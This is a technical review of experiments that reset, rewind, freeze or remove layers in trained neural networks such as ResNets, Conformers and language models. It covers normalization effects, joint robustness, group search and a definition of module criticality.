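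To explain why a ResNet tolerates deletion and a VGG doesn't, Veit and colleagues wrote out the network as a collection of paths. For two blocks, the output is

$$y_2 = x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big).$$

The input can go through both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, which makes four paths. Deleting the first block leaves $x + F_2(x)$, which has two paths. In general, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. A VGG has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of the paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks.

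The picture of separate paths is helpful but not exact. $F_2$ is nonlinear, so $F_2(x + F_1(x))$ does not split into one part for $x$ and another for $F_1(x)$, and the paths are not really separate networks whose outputs are combined. Counting paths also treats all blocks alike, so it cannot explain why a reset hurts at the start of a stage but not in the middle. Explaining that requires distinguishing between the two kinds of skip connection.

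### Resetting single convolutions in ResNet-18

Resetting a whole critical block doesn't show which part of it causes the damage. Chatterji and colleagues ran a finer test by resetting one module at a time. Their 18-layer ResNet has 21 modules: the input convolution, two convolutions in each of eight blocks, three convolutions in skip connections, and the final linear layer. They trained it on CIFAR10 without batch normalization and stopped when the training loss fell below 0.19. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they used weight decay.

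The second convolution of block 1 in stage 2 was the one module that stood out in training error. Block 1 is most likely the block that changes the shape, because Chiyuan Zhang had shared the code of the 2019 experiments with Chatterji and colleagues, and Zhang numbers blocks from one. If so, the finer test locates the sensitive part in the same place as the coarser one and narrows it down to a single convolution. Sensitivity would then vary within a critical block, since the first convolution of the same block did not stand out.

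It is less clear why this convolution is special. Stages 3 and 4 also begin with a change of shape, so the stage structure does not explain why stage 2 is different. Chatterji and colleagues compared the internal activity of the original and rewound networks and found that similarity declined gradually after a critical module was rewound. The cause may therefore lie partly in how later modules respond to the altered signal.

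Replacing a single module's weights with fresh random ones does far more harm, at least in the pretrained ImageNet model, a 34-layer ResNet, that Mason-Williams and colleagues tested one module at a time. The model classified 73.3% of the test images correctly before any reset.

| Module re-randomized | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolution at the input | 0.4 |
| First convolution in a block | 2.5 |
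| Second convolution in a block | 36.4 |
| Convolution in a skip connection | 15.8 |
| Output layer | 0.1 |

These numbers seriously qualify the claim that residual blocks survive re-randomization. Re-randomizing the first convolution in a block nearly always destroyed the network's performance, even though the skip connection was still in place. Results for the second convolution varied widely. The reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 20 points across blocks and random draws, so some second convolutions were far easier to replace than others.

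Several differences could explain the contrast with the 2019 results. Zhang and colleagues randomized the whole block, whereas here a trained second convolution received the output of a random first one and may have turned it into a signal much larger than $x$. This ResNet also used batch normalization, whose stored averages no longer match the activations after a reset, and its fresh weights may have differed in scale from the original ones. No experiment separates these causes. The evidence so far shows only that the 2019 networks tolerated fresh weights in whole residual blocks with identity skip connections, and that this does not carry over to single convolutions in a standard pretrained model.

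### Whether large networks limit their own complexity

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the patterns of width, depth and task difficulty that a network with more capacity than its task requires keeps its complexity low by restricting the number of critical layers. Capacity here means everything the architecture could represent, while complexity refers only to the function that training produced. If they are right, this would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data.

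The argument runs through generalization bounds, which are guarantees about error on new data. The simplest bounds add a penalty $\mathcal{B}$ to the training error, and the penalty grows with the number of weights $m$ and shrinks with the number of training examples $n$. Suppose one can re-initialize a fraction $\rho$ of the weights at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$ in training error. The initial values contain no information about the data, so only the other weights count:

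$$R_{\text{reset}} \le \hat{R} + \varepsilon + \mathcal{B}\big((1-\rho)m,\, n\big).$$

$\hat{R}$ is the training error of the intact network and $R_{\text{reset}}$ is the expected error of the reset network on new data.

The argument is valid, but the resulting bound is of little practical use. The digit network has 334,336 weights, not counting biases. Resetting its second layer removes 65,536 from the count, leaving 268,800 weights for 60,000 training images. Even if all the upper layers could be reset together, the first layer alone would leave 200,704. Bounds of this type are uninformative when the weights outnumber the examples so heavily. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are usually trivial for deep networks, and in the journal abstract they call parameter counting too coarse for studying generalization. The guarantee also applies only to the reset network, which nobody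 intends to use. Finally, layers that are robust one at a time often fail when reset together, so their weights cannot simply be added up to get a large $\rho$.

The word "restricting" is also a problem because it suggests that training holds something back. In the experiments, wide networks had more robust layers after training, but wide random layers also preserve more information about their input before any training. Some of the effect of width could come from that alone. It can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh random layer of the same width fails completely in the digit network. Training must therefore have fitted the other layers to the initial values, but neither observation requires a tendency toward simplicity.

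The number of critical layers may also be the wrong measure of complexity. Chatterji and colleagues derived a different bound, in which generalization depends on the summed criticality of all modules rather than on how many are critical. Under that bound, a network with one extremely critical module could be more complex than a network with several mildly critical ones. The best-supported claim is that when a network has more capacity than its task needs, many of its layers can individually lose their learned weights without much loss of accuracy. This is evidence of redundancy, which is compatible with low complexity but does not establish it.

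## How normalization, model size and random seed change the result

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can differ in which layers can be reset without much loss of performance. The normalization method, other training settings, random seed and network size all affect the result. An experimenter who tests only one network can therefore mistake an effect of how the network was trained for a property of the layer.

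### Batch normalization and weight decay

Zhang and colleagues left batch normalization and weight decay out of their main runs, but also trained networks with one or both. The table gives the test error (%) of some of these networks before any reset.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Weight decay | Batch normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
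| ResNet18, ImageNet | 41.1 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.8 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 25.0 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.9 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 22.6 |

Leaving out both techniques led to more errors, especially on ImageNet, where a 50-layer ResNet trained with both made fewer errors than a 152-layer one trained with neither. If the contrast between robust and critical layers appeared only in networks trained without them, we would learn little from it about the networks people use in practice.

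Zhang and colleagues found that the contrast between robust and critical layers was still pronounced in a VGG16 trained with weight decay and in 50-layer ResNets trained with both weight decay and normalization. However, they showed these results only as heatmaps, so it is hard to tell how much either technique changed the damage from resetting a particular layer.

Weight decay could also make resetting a layer harmful even if the layer has learned nothing. Chatterji and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, a starting step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Under these settings, a weight that gets no gradient from the training data shrinks by about 18% per epoch, to 14% of its initial size after ten epochs. Re-initializing a layer of such weights would make them about seven times larger. In a residual block, $F(x)$ could go from a small addition to $x$ to a large one.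 Real layers do get some gradient from the data, so the effect is probably smaller in practice, but no reset experiment has measured it.

### The checkpoint 1 anomaly

In some of the ResNets, Zhang and colleagues found that for many layers, rewinding the layer to its weights after one epoch of training (checkpoint 1) did more damage than rewinding it to its initial random weights (checkpoint 0). This happened in the 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR10 with both batch normalization and weight decay, and under two of the training recipes on ImageNet. One would expect the checkpoint 1 weights to work at least as well in the finished network as the random ones.

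The paper suggests that aggressive learning in the first epoch makes large changes to the weights or to the stored statistics, and that the network gradually rebalances its layers into a more robust state later, when it already classifies most training images correctly. In the CIFAR10 network, a few layers were indeed farther from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training. The ImageNet evidence is weaker. One appendix says the link between distance and damage is no longer clear on ImageNet, while the next reports similar observations on both datasets.

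Because of this anomaly, anyone who did not save checkpoint 0 and uses the copy from the end of the first epoch instead may overestimate how critical layers are. The anomaly also makes it harder to say how early a layer had usable weights, because a layer may work when reset to checkpoint 0, fail at checkpoint 1 and work again at a later checkpoint.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

Batch normalization uses batch statistics in training but stored averages in testing, and *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) examines the inconsistencies this can cause. For each channel, the test-time output is

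$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a common default setting, each training batch moves the stored values a tenth of the way toward its own mean and variance.

Suppose a trained convolution produces values with mean 2 and standard deviation 4 in some channel, and after a reset the same channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Normalizing with the stored mean and standard deviation from training gives a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.125. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, zero is now four standard deviations above the mean, so a ReLU sets nearly every value to zero. If the mean and variance were recomputed after the reset, about half the values would pass through the ReLU.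 The same random weights could therefore make the layer look critical with stored statistics and robust with recomputed ones. Later normalization steps have the same problem, since the reset changes their input too.

This is an inference, because none of the reset studies compared stored averages with recomputed ones. Related experiments suggest that the effect can be large. *REPAIR* (2022) describes averaging the weights of two trained 20-layer ResNets after matching their units. The averaged network reached 34.7% accuracy with batch normalization and 88.4% with layer normalization, which computes its statistics afresh for each example. Correcting the mean and variance of each channel brought both to 92.0%. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) reports a similar problem when joining parts of separately trained networks. Accuracy was 32.4% with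 stored training averages and much higher with statistics from the test images. Both procedures disturb a network more widely than a single reset does, so the effect of a reset may well be milder.

Stale averages might also explain the checkpoint 1 anomaly. If a convolution feeds directly into batch normalization, doubling its weights doubles the standard deviation of its output, and the normalization cancels the change. The weights can therefore grow or shrink during training without affecting the normalized output. Suppose they grow in the first epoch and weight decay later shrinks them to a third of that size. The stored variance then fits the small final weights, and the checkpoint 1 weights produce outputs three times too large. Recomputing the averages after rewinding would test this idea. If the anomaly disappeared, the checkpoint 1 weights were usable all along. The explanation would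 not work for a network trained without weight decay, because nothing would shrink the weights again.

Recomputing the averages requires training data but no labels. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned intrusion detectors, averages over 200 batches of 4,096 training records. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released networks, gives a stricter procedure that fits the normalization layers one after another, so that each receives inputs that already reflect the corrected layers below. A simpler method is to run the whole network in training mode and average the batch statistics, but the results then depend on how the examples are divided into batches. The audit also found that the data should go through the same random cropping and other changes as in training. Using the test-time version instead made the result more than two percentage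 points worse.

### Adam and Fixup

Chatterji and colleagues saw a similar pattern of critical modules when they varied the training of their 18-layer ResNet. They tried Adam in place of gradient descent with momentum as the optimizer, and Fixup in place of Kaiming initialization, a standard scheme that scales the random weights according to the number of inputs.

Adam adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move a fair distance. If critical modules were simply those with the largest gradients, Adam should have made critical and robust modules harder to tell apart. The result is some evidence against that explanation, which Zhang and colleagues had already doubted.

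Fixup initialization is designed for training residual networks without normalization. In its standard form, the last convolution of each residual block starts at zero, so the block initially passes its input through unchanged. Resetting that convolution to zero after training removes nearly everything the block adds, so the test is much closer to deleting the block than it is under Kaiming initialization. The pattern still looked similar, which is encouraging.

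These checks cover one architecture, and Chatterji and colleagues published them as heatmaps without numbers. None of their ResNets used batch normalization, so the checks don't show whether the choice of optimizer or initialization would matter in a network that uses it.

### Normalization in speech recognition models

The most thorough study of how training recipe and model size affect the results of resetting layers is in speech recognition. Zhou and colleagues trained Conformers of three sizes, each five times from scratch, on LibriSpeech, which has about 960 hours of transcribed English audiobook recordings for training. They mainly reported word error rate on the harder of the two test sets, but results were consistent across all four evaluation sets.

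| Model | Total weights | Encoder layers | Weights per layer | Share of model in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.3 million | 16 | 0.5 million | 4.9% |
| Medium | 30.7 million | 16 | 1.6 million | 5.2% |
| Large | 118.6 million | 17 | 6.3 million | 5.3% |

A standard Conformer uses batch normalization in its convolution modules. Zhou and colleagues trained the large model once with batch normalization and once with group normalization, then re-randomized each layer. The model with group normalization was more robust to the resets, so they used group normalization in all their other experiments.

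Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group, separately for every example. It works the same way in training and testing and has no stored averages to go out of date. This fits the mismatch explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models were trained separately and batch normalization may have made the layers depend more on one another. Recomputing the averages after each reset in the batch-normalized model could distinguish between these explanations. If that model then did as well as the group-normalized one, stale averages caused the difference.

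Zhou and colleagues say their result confirms an earlier finding that batch normalization disrupts the formation of robust layers, and that the 2019 experiments left it out for this reason. However, Zhang and colleagues said in May 2019 that they left it out to limit outside influences on the weights, and they still saw a clear contrast between layers when they used it. The two studies are compatible if batch normalization increases the damage from resets without erasing the differences between layers. The effect could also be stronger in Conformers than in ResNets.

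### Larger models and repeated runs

Zhou and colleagues found robust layers in all three sizes, but larger models had more of them. A single layer holds about 5% of the weights in each model, so the large model's advantage does not come from resetting a smaller share of its weights. The models also have nearly the same number of layers, so they differ mainly in width. The result therefore agrees with those for fully connected image classifiers, whose upper layers became more robust as they became wider. Zhou and colleagues trained all three models on the same 960 hours of speech, and they suggest that the extra robustness comes from having more weights than the task needs.

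The larger models were also more consistent from run to run. In the largest, several layers could be re-randomized with a word error rate close to that of the intact model, and the error rate varied little over the five runs. Some of this consistency is expected in a model with more robust layers, because if resetting a layer never does much damage, the damage can't vary much either.

The 100 digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues show the same relationship in more detail. After re-initialization, the loss of accuracy had a standard deviation between networks of about 9 points for layer 1, 3.3 points for layers 2 and 6, and 0.8 points for layer 4, the most robust. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, the losses of five networks would typically span about 22 points for layer 1 and 2 points for layer 4. Five runs are enough to tell these two layers apart, but not to rank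 similar ones. Even with 100 networks, it is unclear whether layer 2 or layer 6 is more critical, because their average losses differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the two vary independently.

The amount of training matters too. Zhou and colleagues re-randomized layers in models at several stages of training. Early on, robust layers were spread more widely through the encoder, and the separation between robust and critical layers became distinct only later. A model that stopped training early may therefore give a different answer from a fully trained one. (This is not rewinding, since the whole network was at the earlier stage.)

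### Weight change in each module

Resetting every layer takes many evaluations of a large model, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a signal in the weights themselves. They defined a measure called churn for module type $m$ in layer $l$ at training step $t$:

$$c^{m,l}(t) = \frac{\lVert W^{m,l}(t) - W^{m,l}(0)\rVert_F}{\max_{l'} \lVert W^{m,l'}(t) - W^{m,l'}(0)\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the numerator is the distance between the module's weights and their initial values. The denominator is the largest such distance for the same type of module across all layers. If one kind of attention matrix moved by 2, 3 and 8 in three layers, its churn would be 0.25, 0.375 and 1. The measure shows which layers changed most, but not whether attention modules changed more than convolutions.

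In the large model, attention modules changed more in the higher layers, which were also more likely to be critical. Convolution modules changed by roughly the same amount throughout. The attention pattern emerged during training and was stable across random seeds. It was weaker in the medium model and absent in the small one, so it would be of little use for choosing layers there. (Whether weight change predicts criticality in general is a separate question.)

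### Using the ranking to choose where to drop weights

Zhou and colleagues then used the ranking of layers in federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their own data. Their method, federated dropout, removes whole rows and columns from the weight matrices before sending the model to a phone, so the phone has less to download, train and send back.

For this they used a streaming Conformer, which transcribes speech as it arrives. They first trained it on 373,000 hours of speech from sources such as YouTube and telephone calls. They then fine-tuned it in a simulation of federated learning on 27,000 hours of utterances averaging 4.6 seconds, which they had kept out of the first stage.

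| Where dropout applied during fine-tuning | Share of weights dropped | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 most critical layers, 50% each | 8% | 6.9 |
| 3 most critical layers, 50% each | 9% | 7.0 |
| 4 most critical layers, 50% each | 10% | 7.3 |
| 2 most robust layers, 50% each | 9% | 6.3 |
| 3 most robust layers, 50% each | 10% | 6.5 |
| 4 most robust layers, 50% each | 12% | 6.6 |
| All encoder layers, 20% each | 11% | 6.6 |

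Dropping weights from the four most robust layers gave a word error rate of 6.6%, compared with 7.3% for the four most critical, even though it removed more weights. It removed more because layer 4, the most robust, is twice the size of the others. With 9% of weights dropped in both cases, the error rate was 6.3% for the robust layers and 7.0% for the critical ones. With 10% dropped, the rates were 6.5% and 7.3%.

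The advantage over applying dropout evenly across layers is much smaller. Targeting the four most robust layers gave the same error while dropping 12% of the weights instead of 11%. The table also doesn't include a run without dropout or show how much results varied across repeated runs, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points may not mean much.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The paper reports a relative improvement of 11–12% from targeting robust rather than critical layers when the number of dropped weights is equal. The 2022 conference poster by Zhou and colleagues gives 7% and 22% for what appear to be the same two comparisons. All versions favor the robust layers, which suggests that a ranking from resets can help choose where to drop weights during later training. However, getting this ranking requires first training a model and resetting its layers one by one.

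### Controls for a credible test

An experimenter can guard against most of these problems with a few additions to the basic procedure:

- Include a network trained with the normalization and weight decay that people normally use for that architecture, and report its error before any reset.
- If the network uses batch normalization, score each reset with the stored averages and again with recomputed ones. Recompute them for the intact network as well, so that the baseline gets the same treatment.
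- Repeat harmful re-initializations with the initial weights scaled to the overall size of the trained ones. If the damage disappears, it came from the size of the weights.
- Save checkpoint 0 itself, and don't use a copy from the end of the first epoch in its place.
- Train at least five networks from different seeds, and show the spread for each layer. Ranking layers with similar damage may take far more.
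- Compare networks only after training has converged, and report what share of the weights each reset replaces.

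## Resetting, freezing or removing several layers together

Joint robustness is how well a network performs after several layers are reset at the same time. It is often much worse than single-layer tests suggest. Each of those tests leaves every other layer trained, so a network that tolerates resetting any one of its robust layers may not tolerate resetting all of them at once.

Zhang and colleagues recognized this gap in their argument that large networks limit their own complexity, and they tested several groups of layers.

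### Which groups survived

The experiments re-initialized groups of layers in a digit classifier with five layers of 256 units each and an output layer, and groups of residual blocks in ResNets trained on CIFAR10.

| Network | Parts reset together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network | All layers above the first | Clearly not robust |
| Digit network | Two of every three layers | Slightly better |
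| Digit network | Every other layer | About half the layers can be robust together |
| ResNet18 | All blocks except the first in each stage | Relatively robust |
| Deeper ResNets | All blocks except the first in each stage | Not robust |
| ResNet50 | The same, but only in stages 1 and 4 | Slightly better |
| ResNets | Every other block | Better still |

In the digit network, each of the five layers above the first is robust when reset alone. But resetting all five together leaves only the first layer trained, so even the ten digit scores come from untrained weights. Resetting alternate layers leaves trained layers in between, which can probably correct some of the distortion before the next reset layer adds more.

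Spacing may also explain why ResNet18 did well. It has two blocks per stage, so leaving out the first block of each stage puts four blocks in the group, and no two are adjacent. With the same rule, the group has 12 blocks in ResNet50 and 46 in ResNet152, mostly in long consecutive runs.

Half of a network's layers can contain much less than half of its weights. The digit network has 465,408 weights, not counting biases, and 200,704 of them are in the critical first layer. A group of alternating layers that excludes the first layer contains at most 133,632 weights, or 29% of the total.

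### A toy calculation

Suppose a classifier scores the correct class 5 points above the next-highest class, and resetting any one of three layers reduces this lead by 2 points. The numbers are invented, and the last column uses the logistic loss from the two-layer example.

| Layers reset | Lead of the right class | Correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes | 0.007 |
| One | 3 | Yes | 0.049 |
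| Two | 1 | Yes | 0.313 |
| Three | −1 | No | 1.313 |

Each of the three layers is perfectly robust when judged by accuracy, and so is any pair. The third reset causes the error only because the first two had already removed most of the lead. Examples in a real test set have leads of many different sizes, so accuracy falls more gradually as more layers are reset.

Whether the damage from several resets adds up also depends partly on the measure. Each reset lowers the lead by exactly 2 points, but three resets together raise the loss by 1.31, about ten times the sum of the increases from resetting each layer alone.

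### Why real costs need not add up

In some networks the losses in accuracy do nearly add up. In their experiment with random blocks, Zhang and colleagues also randomized one block in each of several stages at once. In the ResNet with four stages, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by 0.44 percentage points with one random block, 0.95 with two and 1.84 with four. If the losses added, they would be 0.88 for two and 1.76 for four. The random blocks were always in different stages, with a trained layer between them.

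Deleting blocks after training also does gradual damage. When Veit and colleagues deleted random blocks from their 54-block ResNet, the error rose smoothly with the number of deletions and was around 20% after ten. They view the network as a collection of paths, and ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$, a reduction by a factor of 1,024 (not about a million, as they state). Deleting almost any one of those blocks alone made no noticeable difference, so the 20% error is far higher than the single deletions would suggest.

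The most complete measurements come from language models, where Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 combinations of removed layers. They worked with groups of two adjacent layers in most of their tests, and measured the increase in loss $c$ after removing one or more groups. The interaction between groups $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\}).$$

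If the damage from removing each group added up, $I_{ij}$ would be zero. It was positive for non-critical groups close to each other, so removing both did more damage than the two single removals combined. The interaction faded with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. When four or more groups were removed, the best choice in every model consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, which agrees with the better results for spaced groups in image classifiers.

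Critical groups had large negative interactions, because once one removal has ruined a model, further removals can't make it much worse. So even if removing a group together does much less damage than the sum of the individual removals, the group isn't always safe to remove.

Su and colleagues ruled out the shape of the loss curve as the source of the positive interactions, though the toy calculation might suggest it. They also found that the change in the model's raw output scores after a joint removal differed by 50% to 70% from the sum of the separate changes, so the model's internal response was not additive. Another possible explanation is that if two layers do much the same job, a network can lose either one with little damage but not both. This had partial support, since in two of the four models, groups that computed more similar functions interacted more strongly, even after accounting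 for distance.

A later layer may also compensate for a damaged one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a language model with 7 billion weights and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs recorded on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the word the intact model had favored, which partly made up for the loss. Disabling both layers would remove this backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this account, with evidence that such components already oppose each other in the intact model rather than in response to the damage. On either account, testing layers one at a time can understate the damage from disabling them together.

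Resetting several layers together can do much more damage if the replacement weights have the wrong scale. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the weights of transformer blocks with random values that kept the original rank order, starting from the deepest block. After two blocks were replaced, perplexity was more than 100,000 times its original value in all three models. Restoring the weights' original mean and variance made the collapse considerably later and less severe. A joint reset can therefore fail because small errors of scale multiply from block to block, even if the error in each block would do little harm alone.

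### Searching for a group that works

Zhang and colleagues noted that one could in principle test every possible group of layers. The five upper layers of the digit network form 31 groups. The 12 blocks in ResNet50 form 4,095, which is still feasible to test, but the 46 blocks in ResNet152 form about 70 trillion.

The shortcut that takes the least compute is to rank layers by how much performance drops when each is reset alone, then reset the lowest-ranked ones together. This ignores interactions between layers, which are strongest when the layers are close together, as the lowest-ranked ones tend to be in language models. When Su and colleagues removed four groups this way, perplexity was 33% above the best possible in one model and 581% above it in another.

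A greedy search accounts for interactions by testing layers in combination. It finds the layer whose reset does the least harm, leaves it reset, tests resetting each remaining layer as well, and repeats this until enough layers are reset. Choosing 23 of 46 blocks this way takes 805 evaluations. In the tests by Su and colleagues, greedy removal found the best combination in 13 of 20 cases. It can't undo an early choice. A refined version that also tried moving selected groups to other positions found the best combination in 16 cases on every run and in two more cases on some runs.

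Another approach is to estimate the damage from single layers and pairs. Let $x_i = 1$ if layer $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise. The predicted damage is

$$\hat{c}(x) = \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of layer $i$ alone. For 46 blocks this requires 46 single tests and 1,035 pair tests, after which a computer can score any combination without running the network.

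Critical layers can make the formula fail badly. Suppose resetting any one of three critical layers raises the loss by 5, and resetting any two also raises it by 5, because the first reset already breaks the network. Each pair has an interaction of −5, so the formula predicts that resetting all three raises the loss by $15 - 15 = 0$. Su and colleagues observed this failure in practice, with selected combinations 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best ones. Leaving critical layers out of the search avoids the problem.

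The effect of deleting several layers together can be estimated without testing every pair. In *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) multiply each block's output by a factor that starts at 1, and use gradients to estimate how the loss would change if several factors went to 0. This gives a quadratic formula from a single set of calibration data. Scoring all 29 billion ways to remove 8 of 80 blocks took about two days on one processor. A heuristic called tabu search reliably found the lowest-scoring combinations within seconds on the hardest problems the researchers could check.

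The combination with the lowest predicted damage may not be the best. When Jansen and colleagues removed half of the 32 blocks in a Llama model, a candidate ranked much lower beat the top one on several benchmarks after brief retraining. It makes sense to test several candidates on the real network, using one set of data to choose among them and another to report the result. If the same data is used for both, the search may pick a group that happens to suit the test examples.

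### Resetting, freezing and removing

Three procedures that sound alike differ in what the other layers had a chance to learn:

- In a reset after training, the other layers learned alongside a layer that was also changing, and they can't adjust to its replacement.
- In freezing, a layer keeps its initial random weights throughout training, and the other layers learn to work with them.
- In removal before training, the layer never exists, and the other layers learn as part of a shallower network.

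To see whether training could make a whole group of layers unnecessary, Zhang and colleagues froze all residual blocks except the first in each stage, and separately tried removing them. Resetting these same blocks together had failed in the deeper CIFAR10 networks. The table gives test error in percent.

| Dataset and network | Blocks frozen or removed | Full model | Frozen | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
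| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 12 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet101 | 29 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet152 | 46 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 12 | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 29 | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 46 | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The error after removal is the same for all three depths because removal turns them into the same network, with one block per stage.

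On CIFAR10, ResNet152 with 46 blocks frozen at random values has an error of 9.17%, 0.63 points above the full model. Good solutions therefore exist with those blocks untrained, but ordinary training doesn't produce one, since resetting the blocks together afterwards fails. When every block can learn, each apparently comes to contribute something, and the other blocks come to depend on the total. The frozen blocks, however, add almost nothing, since removing them gives an error of 9.23%, a difference of about six images in a test set of 10,000.

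Frozen random blocks matter far more in the deeper ImageNet networks. In the standard ResNet152 design, the 46 blocks that are frozen or removed hold about 83% of the weights. Freezing and removal both leave roughly 10 million weights to train, but the network has an error of 35.75% with the frozen random blocks and 41.50% without them. The trained blocks have evidently learned to use what the random ones compute. The fully trained model has a lower error still, at 31.74%.

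In ResNet50, freezing is worse than removal, by nearly three points on ImageNet, where it gives an error of 44.36%, and by 2.5 points on CIFAR10. The conclusion by Zhang and colleagues that ImageNet networks seem to need the frozen layers therefore holds only for the two deeper ones. It is unclear why 12 random blocks do harm when 29 or 46 help. Batch size can't explain the similar pattern on CIFAR10, where all the networks trained on batches of 128 images, although on ImageNet the deeper networks used 64 instead of 128. The scale of the random weights could be responsible if it varied with depth. Some of the smaller differences may also be chance, since the table doesn't include the spread between runs for freezing or removal.

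Fixed random layers have also worked in transformers. *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) reports that placing frozen random layers between trained ones shortened training and improved performance on translation and language modeling tasks. Unlike removing layers, freezing them doesn't make the finished network faster, because the network still has to compute them. Freezing can save storage, however, because all the frozen random weights can be stored as a single 32-bit random seed, as *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022) notes.

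### Random blocks as a defense against altered images

Zhang and colleagues ran the random-block experiment to see whether random weights would make networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. For each prediction, the program chose a block's random weights from four sets stored for that block, so the attacker could not be sure which version of the network would classify the image.

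This helped greatly against the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack that shifts every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. In a network with two stages of four blocks, one random block raised accuracy under this attack from 12.75% to 69.85%. Under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps, accuracy rose only from 0.33% to 6.71%. A second random block raised this to 9.65% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by another 1.75 points.

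With one random block, the two-stage network has only 32 possible versions (two stages, four blocks and four sets of weights). An attacker who knew the stored weights could compute the gradient for all 32 and look for a change that fools most of them. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks designed for randomized networks would probably break the defense completely.

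## Measuring how critical a layer is on a continuous scale

A full reset can't distinguish between two layers if resetting either one reduces the network to guessing. The network might work again with only a fifth of one layer's training restored, but fail after the other loses a tenth. Chatterji and colleagues defined module criticality to measure such differences. It depends on how far a module's weights can move back toward their initial values, and how much random noise can be added to them there, before training error exceeds a chosen limit. They also summed criticality across modules to predict which architectures would do best on new images, but the evidence for that use is much weaker.

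### The definition

Let $\theta_i^0$ be the initial weights of module $i$ and $\theta_i^F$ its final, trained weights. Every point on the straight line between them has the form

$$\theta_i^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module has its trained weights, and at $\alpha = 0$ it has its initial weights. At $\alpha = 0.2$ it keeps a fifth of the change that training made to each weight. All other modules keep their trained weights throughout.

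The experimenter picks a point on this line, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight in the module, and averages the training error over many noise draws. Some combinations of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ keep this average at or below a limit $\varepsilon$. Module criticality is the lowest value of the following ratio among those combinations:

$$\mu_{i,\varepsilon} = \min_{0 \le \alpha,\,\sigma \le 1} \left\{ \frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert \theta_i^F - \theta_i^0 \rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_i^\alpha + u)\big] \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

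Here $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The numerator is the squared distance from the initial weights, and the denominator is the variance of the noise. A module has low criticality if its weights can stay close to their initial values without having to be precise. Network criticality is the sum of the criticality of all modules.

Chatterji and colleagues picture the region of low error as a valley between the trained and initial weights, and the noise as a ball pushed along it. A robust module has a wide valley that reaches almost to the initial weights, while a critical module's valley becomes too narrow for the ball, or its floor rises, somewhere along the way.

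The limit $\varepsilon$ has to be above the training error of the intact network, or no combination may pass. It also determines which modules the measure can rank. If a module passes at $\alpha = 0$ with even a little noise, the numerator is zero, so its criticality is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes only among modules that exceed the limit after a full reset.

### Searching for the minimum

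A grid search is enough to estimate the number:

```
for each module i:
    D = squared distance between its initial and trained weights
    best = infinity

    for each alpha on a grid from 0 to 1:
        center = (1 - alpha) * initial + alpha * trained
        for each sigma on a grid, from largest to smallest:
            repeat for the chosen number of noise draws:
                set module i to center + noise of size sigma
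                measure training error
            if the average error <= epsilon:
                best = min(best, alpha^2 * D / sigma^2)
                stop trying smaller values of sigma

    copy the trained weights back into module i
    criticality[i] = best

network criticality = sum of criticality[i]
```

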